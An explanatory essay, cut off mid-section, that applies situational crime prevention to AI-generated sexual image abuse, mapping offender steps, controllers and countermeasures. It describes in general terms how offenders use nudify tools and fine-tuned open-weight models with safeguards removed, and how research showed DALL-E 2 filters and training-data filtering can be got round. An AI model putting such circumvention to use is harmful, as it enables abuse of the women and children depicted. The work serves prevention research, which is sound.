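# Situational crime prevention applied to AI-generated sexual image abuse

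## What situational crime prevention is and why it is applied to AI sexual imagery

Situational crime prevention is a branch of criminology that reduces a particular offence by changing the circumstances in which people commit it. Steering locks on cars and a second clerk on a shop's late shift make one kind of offence harder or riskier without making anyone more honest. Other measures reduce the reward or remove excuses. Ronald Clarke's *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997) adds that a measure should target a highly specific form of crime and change the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible.

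Generative image abuse means making, sharing or threatening to share AI-generated sexual imagery of a real person without consent, or making such imagery of children. Imagery of an adult is called synthetic intimate imagery, and imagery of a child is called AI-generated child sexual abuse material, whether or not the child exists. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind these images, uses nearly the same definition but counts threats only when the offender makes them for money.

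Police are poorly placed to deal with AI sexual image abuse after it happens. Dana Mahr (2026) notes in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* that successful prosecutions remain relatively rare, partly because investigators struggle to identify perpetrators and establish jurisdiction across platforms. Companies can do more because an offender normally needs an AI model, a website or app to run it, and often a payment service and a social network, all of which their owners can change. Clarke similarly argued that the shops, schools, transit systems and phone companies whose operations create opportunities for ordinary crime matter more than the courts in preventing it.

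### The images and the tools behind them

People make these images in four main ways. A face swap puts one person's face onto someone else's body, usually a performer's in an existing pornographic picture or video. A nudify tool is an app, website or bot that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual image. Fine-tuning takes a little more work. Someone trains an existing image model on a handful of photographs of one person, which produces a small add-on that makes the model reproduce that person's face or body. (Users call these add-ons LoRAs, after the usual technique, low-rank adaptation.) They mostly use open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify on their own computer, so they can also remove the safeguards. General image editors and chatbots are not designed for this purpose, but they may undress a person on request if the developer has not built in a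 refusal. In the weeks around New Year 2026, users of the social network X replied to women's photographs by asking Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the platform, to undress them.

AI sexual imagery began with face swaps. In 2017, according to Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* (2025), a Reddit user posted fakes that put the faces of female celebrities on the bodies of pornographic performers. A forum formed around them and, according to Mahr, passed 100,000 followers before Reddit banned it. Making the fakes was a hobby at this stage, and the software worked from a series of images of the target's face, which probably helps to explain why celebrities were the first targets. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn et al., 2025) describes the websites that followed, which supplied the tools to users who paid or who posted their results to the site's community.

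By 2026, one photograph was usually enough to make a sexual image of a real person, without skill, time or a stock of footage. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online harms, counted 181 websites where a visitor could upload a picture of a real person and get back a sexual image or video. Together they drew about 40 million unique visitors a month. Most gave away a few images and then charged, with prices as low as $1 an image. A 2023 investigation by the analysis firm Graphika had found 24 million monthly visitors at 34 providers. The two counts used different lists, so the difference does not measure growth, but both show a large audience.

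### Offenders, targets and missing guardians

The theory grew out of research in the early 1970s at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, into why youths ran away from training schools, which were residential institutions for young offenders. Clarke (2012) recalls in *Opportunity Makes the Thief. Really? And So What?* that a school's regime explained running away better than a youth's personality or background did. He and his colleagues reasoned that if surroundings mattered that much inside an institution, they might also matter a good deal outside it.

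Clarke and Derek Cornish developed this into the rational choice view of crime in the mid-1980s. On this view, offenders want commonplace things such as money, status, sex and excitement, and they weigh the effort and risk of getting them by crime against the reward. A decision can be rational in this sense even if it is quick and badly informed. Offenders act on their own estimates, so a measure can work by making a crime seem riskier than it is. Clarke also separates the slow process by which a person becomes willing to commit some type of crime from the short decision to commit one now. Situational measures aim mostly at the short decision. For image abuse, that decision may take a minute when a man has a colleague's photograph and an advert for a nudify tool on his phone, and no reason to think that anyone will find out.

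The American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson supplied the other half of the theory in 1979. They held that a predatory crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same time and place. A guardian is anyone whose presence discourages the crime, such as a neighbour or a doorman, and is usually not a police officer. Crime can therefore rise even if the number of people inclined to it does not. Cohen and Felson attributed much of the growth in American burglary during the 1960s to more homes standing empty in the daytime and to televisions becoming light enough to carry off.

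*Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998) adds that a target is at greater risk the more valuable it is to the offender, the less it weighs, and the easier it is to see and reach. A photograph on a public profile weighs nothing, and anyone can see and copy it. Nudify tools fit another category Clarke proposed, crime facilitators, which also includes cars, credit cards and weapons. Few sites had age checks that could act as guardians. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 163 of its 181 sites were reachable from the United Kingdom in April 2026. Of those, two verified that users were adults, 61 asked visitors to click "yes", and 100 asked nothing.

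One part of the theory needs adjusting because Cohen and Felson assumed that offender and target meet in a physical place, and an offender in image abuse may never be near the person depicted. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, propose treating a website, service or piece of software as a "cyberplace" with a location, a state and a function. Cyberplaces can have guardians too, such as a moderator or a user who flags a post. The idea works well for a social network or a chatbot, but badly for an open-weight model on a private computer, where the offender is the only person present.

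### Five strategies and twenty-five techniques

Clarke's list of preventive techniques grew from twelve to sixteen during the 1990s. Cornish and Clarke's (2003) *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions* extended it to the 25 that practitioners still use, grouped under five strategies. The everyday examples below come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, a one-page chart for police and other practitioners. The image-abuse examples illustrate what each strategy could mean for this offence.

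| Strategy | Techniques | Everyday example | Possible example for image abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Harden targets; control access to facilities; screen exits; deflect offenders; control tools and weapons | Steering locks | A developer trains its image editor to refuse to undress a person in an uploaded photograph |
| Increase the risks | Extend guardianship; assist natural surveillance; reduce anonymity; use place managers; strengthen formal surveillance | Taxi driver IDs | An image service ties each picture it generates to an account with a verified holder |
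| Reduce the rewards | Conceal targets; remove targets; identify property; disrupt markets; deny benefits | Monitoring of pawn shops | Platforms use hash matching, which recognises a known image by its digital fingerprint, to block copies |
| Reduce provocations | Reduce frustrations and stress; avoid disputes; reduce emotional arousal; neutralise peer pressure; discourage imitation | Rapid repair of vandalism | A forum closes threads in which members egg one another on to make images of women they know |
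| Remove excuses | Set rules; post instructions; alert conscience; assist compliance; control drugs and alcohol | Roadside speed displays | A search engine answers a query for nudify tools with a notice about the harm and the law |

Some techniques transfer well to AI image generation. "Screen exits" originally meant measures such as the merchandise tag that sets off an alarm at a shop door, and it also fits a filter that inspects a finished image before the user receives it. "Control drugs and alcohol" has no obvious counterpart. The categories also overlap, since requiring a verified account increases both the user's effort and risk. Cornish and Clarke accept this, regarding the classification as a practical aid and conceding that the same measure can work on different offenders for different reasons.

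Situational prevention may also work against sexual offences. Clarke gives the example of obscene phone calls, which seem to have dropped substantially in New Jersey after the phone company introduced Caller-ID, which threatened callers' anonymity. The callers had acted at a distance and relied on not being known, and the preventive measure was a company's change to its product.

"Reduce provocations" is the newest of the five strategies, and it was added in response to criticism from Richard Wortley, a psychologist who worked on prisons. In a series of papers from 1996, he argued that Clarke's list assumed a person who already wanted to offend, and that situations can also create the wish. He named four ways this happens, all of which have recognisable forms in image abuse. Prompts put the idea in someone's head, as an advert for a nudify tool might. Pressures come from other people, such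 as a group chat in which everyone else has posted an image. Permissions weaken the moral objection ("it's fake, so nobody gets hurt"). Provocations stir up anger or frustration, as a break-up could. Wortley wanted a second table of techniques, as long as Clarke's, to control these "precipitators".

Cornish and Clarke added one column to their table of techniques in response to Wortley, "reduce provocations", using the word more broadly than he did. They moved most of his techniques against permissions into the existing "remove excuses" column and merged many of the rest into the new one. They did this because they thought every crime requires an opportunity, while precipitators are decisive only for some offenders. In their view, a committed predator arrives ready to act, so precipitators matter more for the "mundane offender", whose scruples leave the decision open, and for people who cannot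 leave unpleasant places, especially prisons.

How much this concession matters for image abuse depends on the offender. A person who sells fakes of strangers looks like the committed type, and a notice about harm will probably not deter him. A pupil who alters a classmate's photograph because his friends have done the same is much closer to the mundane type, and he also cannot easily leave his school. Wortley's warning that conspicuous controls can themselves provoke offenders applies to both. Such controls may goad a determined offender into trying harder or going elsewhere.

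Criminologists call that last possibility displacement, meaning that a preventive measure causes offending to move to another place, time, target, method or offence. For example, if a chatbot's developer blocks undressing requests, users may take the same photographs to a nudify site. A measure can also reduce offending beyond the places or methods it targeted, as when users hear that one service reports offenders and grow wary of its rivals too. This is called diffusion of benefits, and Felson and Clarke attribute it to offenders overestimating how far a measure reaches.

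### The objection from root causes

Situational crime prevention met hostility from the start. Clarke quotes an early reviewer of the Home Office work who compared it to playing with one's toes and predicted that it would not catch on. The serious criticism was that it treated symptoms and left the causes of crime alone. Critics usually meant causes such as poverty and bad parenting, but for image abuse they mean misogyny, and there the criticism is stronger than usual.

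According to Mahr, the point of a sexualised deepfake is often to assert power over a woman by exposing and degrading her likeness, which works even when every viewer knows the picture is fake. Leaked private photographs served the same purpose in the 2010s, as did crude photo editing. If the purpose stays the same while the technique changes every few years, a measure against one technique can at best delay the abuse. When Reddit banned its deepfake forum, the content moved elsewhere. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which analysed requests for such images, also found control and public humiliation among the motives, alongside sexual gratification.

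Opportunity, understood as effort, risk and reward, does not explain why the targets are overwhelmingly women, since photographs of men are just as easy to copy. Mahr points to an early nudify app that could produce realistic results only for women, because its developers had trained it only on female bodies. The "situation" that criminologists take as their starting point is therefore partly a product of the attitudes they have set aside. Dvoskin and Kadri, two American law professors writing in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, want to move attention from punishing wrongdoers to the "social determinants of safety", by which they mean a fairer sexual life and more power for people to shape the norms of sexuality online. They also object to systems of sex regulation that reduce people's sexual autonomy. This objection extends to a company that blocks all nudity because doing so is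 simpler than asking who consented.

Felson and Clarke reply that opportunity is as much a "root cause" of crime as any other. They point out that no crime can happen without the physical means to commit it, whereas many people from broken homes never offend. This argument is weak on its own, since electricity is also necessary for image abuse and nobody would call it a root cause. They also need evidence that reducing opportunity reduces the total amount of offending. Clarke recognizes that if opportunity only determines when and where a crime happens, blocking it will just move the crime.

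The timing supports the situational explanation. Misogyny is very old, and Mahr herself traces the shaming of women through images back to the Middle Ages, so it cannot by itself explain why an activity that barely existed before 2017 had tens of millions of monthly visitors nine years later. Online communities hostile to women may also have grown over those years, so the timing is not proof, but cheaper tools are the more obvious explanation. Clarke also claims that easy opportunities draw in people with no earlier disposition to offend. Mahr's position is closer to the situational approach than it sounds, since she also proposes technical safeguards and penalties for platforms, though she objects to the view that these are enough. The situational approach does not really explain why women are the targets, and its defenders would say that it was never meant to.

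The best evidence that opportunity can be a cause in the stronger sense comes from suicide. Domestic gas in Britain used to contain a lot of carbon monoxide, and at the end of the 1950s about half of all suicides in England and Wales were by gas. To save money, suppliers switched from coal gas to oil-based gas, and then to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. According to Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, the annual number of suicides fell 35 per cent between 1963 and 1975, from 5,714 to 3,693, while it kept rising in most other European countries. Suicides by gas almost disappeared, and Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that they fell in step with the carbon monoxide content in every age group and in both sexes.

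The gas was not changed to prevent suicide, and nothing suggests that people had become less unhappy. Other methods were still available, but most people who might have used gas did not turn to them, presumably, as Clarke says, because those methods were harder, more painful or more distasteful. If removing one easy method can reduce the total number of suicides, despite the gravity of the motive, it is hard to maintain that opportunity affects only when and where an act happens. The effect looked smaller in Scotland and the Netherlands, which Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, attribute to a rise in other methods that happened to coincide with the change of gas. They may be right, but displacement would also produce a rise in other methods.

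The comparison with gas is limited because the new supply replaced the old one in people's homes and nobody could get the old kind elsewhere, whereas someone turned away by one nudify site can try another. Clarke's account of steering locks shows how much coverage can matter. Germany required them on every car, old and new, and thefts fell at once and stayed down. England required them only on new cars, and thieves turned to older ones. The situation is roughly the same when one chatbot refuses an edit and its competitors do not.

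## Breaking the offence into steps and finding who controls each one

Clarke's advice to target a highly specific form of crime is hard to follow with generative image abuse, which covers both a boy who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph and a business that sells the means to do this to millions of strangers. Criminologists narrow an offence down by writing a crime script, a step-by-step account of how people commit it, from preparation to aftermath. Derek Cornish introduced the method in 1994, taking the idea from psychologists, who used "script" for the sequence of actions people expect in a familiar situation, such as a restaurant meal.

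### How to write a crime script

The analyst first chooses one type of offence in one kind of setting. She lists the steps in order and notes what the offender needs at each one, such as a tool, a photograph, an account, money or an audience. She then names the controller of each step, the company or person able to change it. A step where a controller can act is an intervention point.

Much depends on how narrowly the analyst first defines the offence. Cornish's levels run from a whole class of crime, such as sexual offending, down to a track, his term for one route through one offence in one setting, such as mugging on the subway. Situational prevention mostly works with tracks because they involve a specific setting, such as a subway platform, that somebody controls. Cornish also proposed a universal script of eight scenes, from preparation to exit. Some later researchers found it hard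 to apply, and one pair cut it to four scenes.

O'Hara, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Crime script analysis for adult image-based sexual abuse*, applied the method to people who misuse real intimate pictures of a current or former partner. They used 19 New Zealand court transcripts on 18 offenders, 17 of them men. After coding how each offender approached the victim and in what setting, they found three tracks. In one, the offender releases, or threatens to release, pictures the victim shared with him. In another, he gets into the victim's phone and sends out pictures he finds there. In the third, he films the victim secretly. Eleven of the 18 offended on a single day, and most did so straight after a break-up, which fits Clarke's emphasis on the quick decision to commit a crime at a particular moment.

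For each stage, O'Hara and colleagues list what three kinds of people could do: the place manager who runs a site or app, the guardian who protects the victim, and the handler who has some influence over the offender, such as a relative or the police. For example, phone companies could require a second login step, and platforms could take pictures down immediately. Many of the other suggestions are general education about consent and break-ups, which tries to change people rather than the setting. The study covers only offenders in one country whom the police caught and the courts dealt with.

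All three scripts depend on the offender obtaining a real intimate picture, a step that generative AI has removed. The offender in New Zealand got his picture because the victim had trusted him, left a phone unlocked or undressed near a camera. O'Hara and colleagues therefore advise people to encrypt such pictures and keep their faces and tattoos out of them. That advice does not protect a woman whose ordinary portrait a colleague can run through a nudify tool. The scripts are still useful for the later stages, because an offender can threaten, humiliate and extort with a fake much as he would with a real picture.

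Leclerc, Drew and colleagues (2021), in *Child sexual abuse material on the darknet*, built their script from police knowledge instead of court records. They recruited 29 Australian online investigators and kept the interviews with the six who worked on the darknet, the part of the internet that people reach only with special software. Each investigator described how offenders proceed while the interviewer sketched the steps and checked them aloud. The team then merged the six sketches into one script with three phases:

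- In the set-up phase, the offender looks for material on the open web, learns that the darknet exists and gets access to it.
- In the completion phase, he joins a site, protects his identity, gets to know other members, and views and shares material.
- In the continuation phase, he leaves, repeats the process, or takes a larger part in the community.

The script pointed police to the open web, which they might have neglected. Offenders rarely reach the darknet without using the open web first, and some return to it afterwards. Investigators can detect them more easily there.

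Leclerc and colleagues argue that listing more steps reveals more points for intervention and so makes stopping the crime more likely. This is only partly right, because a step is useful for prevention only if the offender cannot easily skip it and somebody is able and willing to change it. Using a nudify tool also takes fewer steps than making a face swap did in 2017, which leaves fewer points for intervention.

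### Offenders who need different scripts

People make these images for different reasons, and their reason determines which step rewards them. Flynn et al. interviewed ten Australian adults who had made sexualised deepfakes and 15 who had been victims of them. They found four motives: curiosity about the technology, the wish to hurt someone, the approval of friends, and money, which only victims mentioned. All ten offenders had also shared their images, and seven had misused real intimate images. The sample came from a recruitment company's database, so it probably missed people who do this for a living, and it included nobody under 18.

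The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's analysis of online requests gave more weight to control and humiliation, and found that some users posted the results publicly to attract other users. Offenders in Flynn's interviews more often spoke of jokes, art and curiosity. People probably describe themselves more kindly to an interviewer than to one another, so the requests may be the better guide to motive, although researchers cannot ask anonymous posters to explain themselves.

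The schoolboy with an app most resembles the interviewees who wanted approval. One victim thought the male classmate who targeted her wanted to make his friends laugh. An adult offender who had made fakes of male friends for their stag parties said he enjoyed being the centre of attention. For someone like this, the reward comes when others see the picture, and he will use whatever tool he finds first. One man told Flynn et al. that he had googled for a website and uploaded the picture. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites a 2026 count of nearly 90 schools and 600 pupils affected around the world. The true figures are probably much higher, since many victims tell nobody.

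A former partner who wants revenge may send images to people the victim knows. One man in Flynn's study sent fakes of a woman to chat groups at their workplace, and to another group that included her adult daughter. O'Hara and colleagues saw a similar pattern with real pictures. Men who had been dating the victim tended to publish them, while husbands and live-in partners tended to write to her family, friends or employer. A measure that only removes images from public websites would miss the second group.

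Some offenders cannot make the images themselves and ask someone who can. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 80,366 posts from one board of the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days early in 2026. They identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos and 16,876 requests, three-quarters of which targeted people who were not celebrities. The requester only has to find the board, post a photograph and wait. The maker needs skill, a good computer, an open-weight model and often a fine-tuned variant, and he chooses which requests to fulfil.

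Using face recognition, which probably missed some matches, Cui and colleagues could match only 22.6 per cent of requests to a result. The supply of makers still seems to limit the abuse. Sixty-one makers who posted under a name produced about a fifth of the material, and one of them produced 780 items. These named makers had also opened the five threads that attracted the most requests, and some demanded the target's name and her relationship to the requester. Seventeen of them taught others how to make the images. The study identifies two likely motives, reputation on the board and paid private commissions.

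On these figures, four-fifths of the material would remain even if all 61 makers were removed and none came back. Some of the remaining material may be their own work, since nine in ten posts on the board are anonymous. Removing so few people still looks efficient, and it might reduce requests as well as images, but a requester who gets no answer can turn to a nudify site, which needs no maker. The maker generates the image on his own computer, where no company can intervene, so the controllers within reach are the forum's owners and the services that host models and files. Cui and colleagues therefore want moderators to act on requests, technical guides and links to models as well as on the images.

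The commercial operator wants money and offends continuously, so every day he needs an image model, a web address, hosting, a login system, customers and a way to charge them. According to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, connected groups of operators often run several sites on shared hosting and pay commission to people who send them customers. This offender has the longest script and depends most on ordinary companies.

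The extortionist also wants money but has little use for publicity. Four victims in Flynn's study described something like this. One had a friendly video call with a woman she had met on Facebook, and afterwards received sexual fakes of herself with a threat to send them to her Facebook friends unless she paid. The extortionist needs a face, a list of people whose opinion matters to the victim and a way to receive payment. A social network that hides friend lists from strangers can deny the extortionist that list before any image exists. Removing the image after the extortionist has sent it is too late. Extortion of children by adults needs a separate script, and *Minor-focused sextortion by adult strangers* (Liggett O'Malley, Holt and colleagues, 2023) constructs one from newspaper reports and court cases.

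Offenders who seek sexual imagery of children put more effort into secrecy. The darknet crime script by Leclerc and colleagues predates current image generators, so it has no step in which the offender makes the material himself. If he can now do so, he may need other offenders less, which would give the police one less chance to notice him. But many offenders in that study also wanted contact with people who shared their interests, which a generator does not provide.

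An offence's legal category does not always match its script. A 15-year-old who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph has made AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but the steps he follows are much closer to those of a man making fakes for a stag party than to those of a darknet forum member. Measures designed around such forums would therefore do little to stop him.

### Eleven technologies and the companies behind them

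Once the analyst has the steps, she needs a list of who might control them. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* lists 11 types of technology, grouped by the role each plays in the abuse. The list draws on more than a hundred sources, including research, journalism, company policies and laws, and includes a type only if several sources documented its part in the abuse.

| Role | Technologies | What they give an offender |
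|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; generative AI models; generative AI interfaces | The ability to make the image. An interface is the app, website or chatbot through which a person uses a model |
| Distribution | Distribution channels | Somewhere to post or send it, such as a social network |
| Proliferation and discovery | Deepfake creation communities; search engines; advertisement platforms; app stores | Tools, advice and other people with the same interest |
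| Infrastructural support | Developer platforms; critical service providers | Storage for models and code; web hosting, domain names and logins |
| Monetisation | Payment processors | A way to charge or pay |

Sorting by function keeps the list usable when individual apps disappear and others replace them. It also separates a model from its interfaces, which people tend to lump together. One model can have several interfaces, so a company that restricts its chatbot may leave the same model open through its website. Nudify sites generally do not disclose which model they run, and according to the paper, no known study traces the sites to their models. For a large part of the trade, outsiders therefore cannot tell which developer's model makes the pictures.

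The map covers technologies, so it leaves out controllers such as schools, parents and friends, who may be the only people able to influence a 15-year-old. It does not rank the 11 types or show which of them an offender could do without. Some of the owners, such as the operators of nudify sites, are offenders, so asking them to prevent nudification is unlikely to work.

Much of the existing effort concentrates on the end of the crime script. *Countering the complex, multifaceted nature of nude and sexually explicit deepfakes* (Maras and Logie, 2024) describes an arrangement that leaves platforms and websites to remove the images they host. Removal can limit the damage, but it usually begins after the offender has got much of what he wanted.

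Owners of online communities can act earlier, as Reddit did in 2018 when it banned deepfake pornography. *Dealing with deepfakes* (Kikerpill, Siibak and Valli, 2021) analysed 582 comments that users posted under the company's announcement of the new rules, and appears to be the first study to apply situational crime prevention directly to sexual deepfakes. Users' reactions matter to the strategy of removing excuses, since a rule can trouble someone's conscience only if he accepts that the conduct is wrong. But they are weak evidence about behaviour, because commenters are self-selected and their comments do not show whether anyone stopped making the images.

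Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, studied Reddit discussions started by perpetrators, victims and bystanders. They applied Cohen and Felson's theory that a crime requires an offender, a target and the absence of a guardian. Other users often responded with support and moral reflection, but some played down the harm or were fascinated by the technology. Forum members can thus act as guardians or as an appreciative audience, and the forum's owner has some influence over which role they take.

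### A worked example: a pupil and an app

The table below follows one track, in which a pupil makes a sexual image of a classmate with a phone app. The case is hypothetical and based on the studies above. The techniques come from Cornish and Clarke's list of 25, and the last column gives the most predictable way each measure could fail.

| Step | What he needs | Controller | Technique | Likely failure |
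|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees an advert for a nudify tool | The idea, and a link | Advertising platform | Disrupt markets: refuse the advert | The advertiser returns under another name, or a friend tells him about the tool |
| Installs the app | A listing he can find | App store | Control tools: remove the app and screen new ones | The same service runs as a website |
| Uploads a classmate's photograph | A clear picture of her | Social network; the school, if it published the picture | Conceal targets: make young users' accounts private by default | He is one of her approved followers, or takes the picture himself |
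| Pays | A card or an app store balance | Card network; app store | Disrupt markets: refuse to process the payment | The first images are free |
| Generates the image | A model that will comply | The tool's operator; the model's developer | Harden targets: refuse to undress real people | The operator sells exactly this, and the developer cannot change copies that others have downloaded |
| Shares it in a group chat | An audience | Messaging service | Extend guardianship: make reporting quick and act on reports | Nobody in the group reports it |
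| Enjoys the reaction | Friends who approve, and adults who do not know | School; parents; friends | Neutralise peer pressure: agree in advance how staff and pupils will respond | Friends join in, or staff treat it as a prank |

The pupil can skip most of the steps that respectable companies control. He can search for a tool without seeing an advert, use a website instead of an app, and settle for a free image instead of paying. He cannot skip getting a photograph or generating the image. Photographs of a classmate are easy to find, and the operator who controls the generating step profits from it. General-purpose chatbots are an exception, since their developers usually have a reputation to protect and can build in a refusal.

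Traffic figures suggest that many visitors reach nudify sites without adverts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that display adverts brought 2.7 per cent of visits to the ten most popular sites and social media 3.6 per cent, while search engines brought 25 per cent and 52.4 per cent came from people who went straight to the site. These figures probably understate how much adverts matter for first-time visitors, such as the pupil in the example, because someone who arrives through an advert once and returns ten times by typing the address is counted mostly as a direct visitor.

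Weak measures may still have a substantial combined effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the advertising platform, the app store, the card network and the messaging service each put off one in five of the pupils who get that far. If the four effects were independent, only about 41 per cent of the pupils would complete the offence (0.8⁴). They are not independent, because a pupil who finds a free website through a search engine avoids the first three controllers, and 80 per cent of pupils taking that route would complete the offence. This is why a route that avoids several controllers matters more than the strength of any one measure.

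Sharing comes near the end of the offence, but it deserves more attention because a pupil who wants his friends' approval gets little from an image he keeps to himself. Flynn's interviewees most often shared by direct message, including in private group chats, so a moderator would seldom have seen the picture unless a recipient reported it. A classmate in the chat who objects, or a school that has made the consequences of sharing clear, could therefore reduce the reward more than a platform's automatic checks. No study here has tested this on pupils.

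Controls on the operator's script can still work when the pupil is able to skip steps in his own. A pupil may never see an advert, make a payment or know who hosts the site, but the operator needs customers, income and hosting for as long as he stays in business. A pupil whose card payment is blocked can use a free trial instead, whereas a card network that refuses the operator's account threatens the income that funds the free trials.

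## Model developers and model-sharing sites: making the images harder to produce

Nudify sites and hobbyists who make images at home nearly always depend on an image model that someone else trained. The model's developer has already decided which pictures to train it on, which requests to refuse, whether users may edit photographs of real people, whether anyone can download the model, and what records to keep. Most of these decisions affect how much effort the abuse takes, while record-keeping affects the offender's risk of being caught.

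### What to leave out of the training data

Image models learn from captioned pictures, often billions of them, which developers collect from the web with little checking. LAION-5B, a public dataset of about five billion captioned pictures, came out in March 2022. In December 2023 the researcher David Thiel reported that it contained child sexual abuse material, and a cleaned version followed in August 2024. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that developers had by then used the original widely, including to train Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models from Stability AI. Cleaning the dataset did not change the models people had already downloaded.

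Thiel matched hashes against databases of known abuse images. Ding and Suresh (2025) explain in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that this works less well for adults. Any sexual image of a child is illegal, so the authorities can keep a database of them, but nothing in a sexual image of an adult shows whether she consented.

Removing every abuse image from the training data would still not be enough, because a model can combine things it learned separately. In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) trained models on pictures of blonde people and, separately, pictures of people wearing glasses. The models could then produce blonde people in glasses, although no training picture showed both. A model that has seen ordinary pictures of children and sexual pictures of adults might combine those too.

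In their 2024 Safety by Design recommendations, the American child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human advise developers, among other measures, to keep pictures of children out of any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google were among the companies that pledged to follow the recommendations. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) was the first test of whether this kind of filtering prevents abuse imagery.

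The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. The best detected 93.9 per cent of them, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions. They then trained image models from scratch on two datasets, one of 2.3 million pictures and one of 34.3 million, with and without filtering out pictures of children. Because generating abuse imagery would have been illegal, they used pictures of a child wearing glasses as a substitute, and paid people to judge whether each generated picture showed a child wearing glasses.

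Filtering made the stand-in only slightly harder to produce. Creţu and colleagues calculated how many attempts would give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. For the filtered models it was 12 attempts on the smaller dataset and nine on the larger, and an automated search for better wording cut these to nine and seven. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the figure of 12 implies that between a fifth and a quarter of single attempts succeeded. Filtering had a clearer effect on apparent age, since the children in the pictures looked about 15 on average instead of seven or eight.

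Both effects shrank once the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on 1,000 pictures of children. The stand-in then needed at most one more attempt than with an unfiltered model. Filtering also made no significant difference to models they had tuned to reproduce one particular child.

A perfect filter would do better, but only while the developer keeps control of the model. To imitate one, Creţu and colleagues asked an existing model for a cartoon character that first appeared after its training, and no request worked. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of the character, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses, which stood in for sexual content. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, and none to open-weight ones. They acknowledge that glasses are an imperfect substitute, and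 sexual content may be harder or easier to generate.

The filter also had drawbacks for ordinary users. On the smaller dataset, the best detector wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the pictures without children, and filtering removed more than a quarter of the dataset. One filtered model became worse at drawing playgrounds. Mothers looked older in the generated images, and on the larger dataset women looked more like paintings than photographs. A more precise detector fixed some of these problems but caused others.

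### What happened when one developer filtered sexual content

The other option is to remove adult sexual content from the training data and keep ordinary images of children. Stability AI did roughly this with one generation of Stable Diffusion but not with the one before it, so comparing the two is about as close to a natural experiment as the subject offers. Kamachee and colleagues counted the fine-tuned variants of each generation on Civitai, the largest site for sharing models that make sexual content. They report the number of sexual variants and the ratio of sexual to other variants. The last column below is calculated from these figures.

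| Generation | First release | Sexual content in the training data | Sexual variants | Other variants (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | August 2022 | Little filtering | 37,075 | 76,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | November 2022 | Filtered out | 186 | 900 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | July 2023 | Not disclosed; apparently included again | 19,015 | 28,000 |

Most of the fall from 37,075 sexual variants to 186 happened because people hardly used the second generation for anything. Variants of every other kind also fell about eightyfold. The filter may have put people off, since users complained online that the model was poor for nudity, celebrities and artists' styles. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may also have contributed.

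The table also does not show that people made fewer sexual images, because the first generation could still be downloaded. It does suggest that people will not necessarily restore what a developer has removed if an easier model is available. This is compatible with the laboratory result, in which Creţu and colleagues showed that a determined person can undo filtering, since users of Stable Diffusion mostly did not bother. If every capable model were filtered in the same way, more users might undo the filtering or more might give up, and nobody has been able to observe which.

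The quality of the filtering also matters. The developer of one open-weight family of video models reported in a single sentence that it had filtered sexual content from its training data, but people used those models to make 66.5 per cent of the sexual videos on the forum board that Cui and colleagues studied.

### What to refuse

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can check each request before the model processes it and each image before the user receives it. When OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, and it screened the output. It had also filtered sexual content from the training data. Researchers later got some sexual images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people. Derivatives of Stable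 Diffusion, which was released four months later, became standard tools for making such images. The comparison is encouraging, but OpenAI applied all its safeguards at once, so nobody can tell which of them mattered.

Request filters do little against nudify tools. Ding and Suresh observe that keyword blocking assumes an honest operator and a dishonest user who types what he wants, whereas the user of a nudify tool need not type anything. A filter could help only if the tool's operator relied on another company's model and that company checked the pictures sent through its service.

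Developers normally build a filter by showing it many examples of what it should catch, but they lack examples of child abuse imagery because most organisations cannot lawfully hold it. Kale and colleagues add that the requests testers invent may not resemble what offenders type. They propose that companies share the attempts they catch, through programmes such as the one run by the Tech Coalition, an industry body.

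How much a filter hinders legitimate users depends on what it blocks. A filter that blocks all nudity also stops life drawing, medical illustration and adults making sexual pictures of themselves. Some pictures, such as the medical images of children that Kale and colleagues mention, are hard to classify. A filter that blocks only nudity misses some abusive images. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites reporting by the magazine WIRED that people have used OpenAI's and Google's chatbots to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis. Such a picture may humiliate the woman almost as much as a nude one, but a swimwear shop has good reason to ask for something similar.

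### Whether to edit photographs of real people

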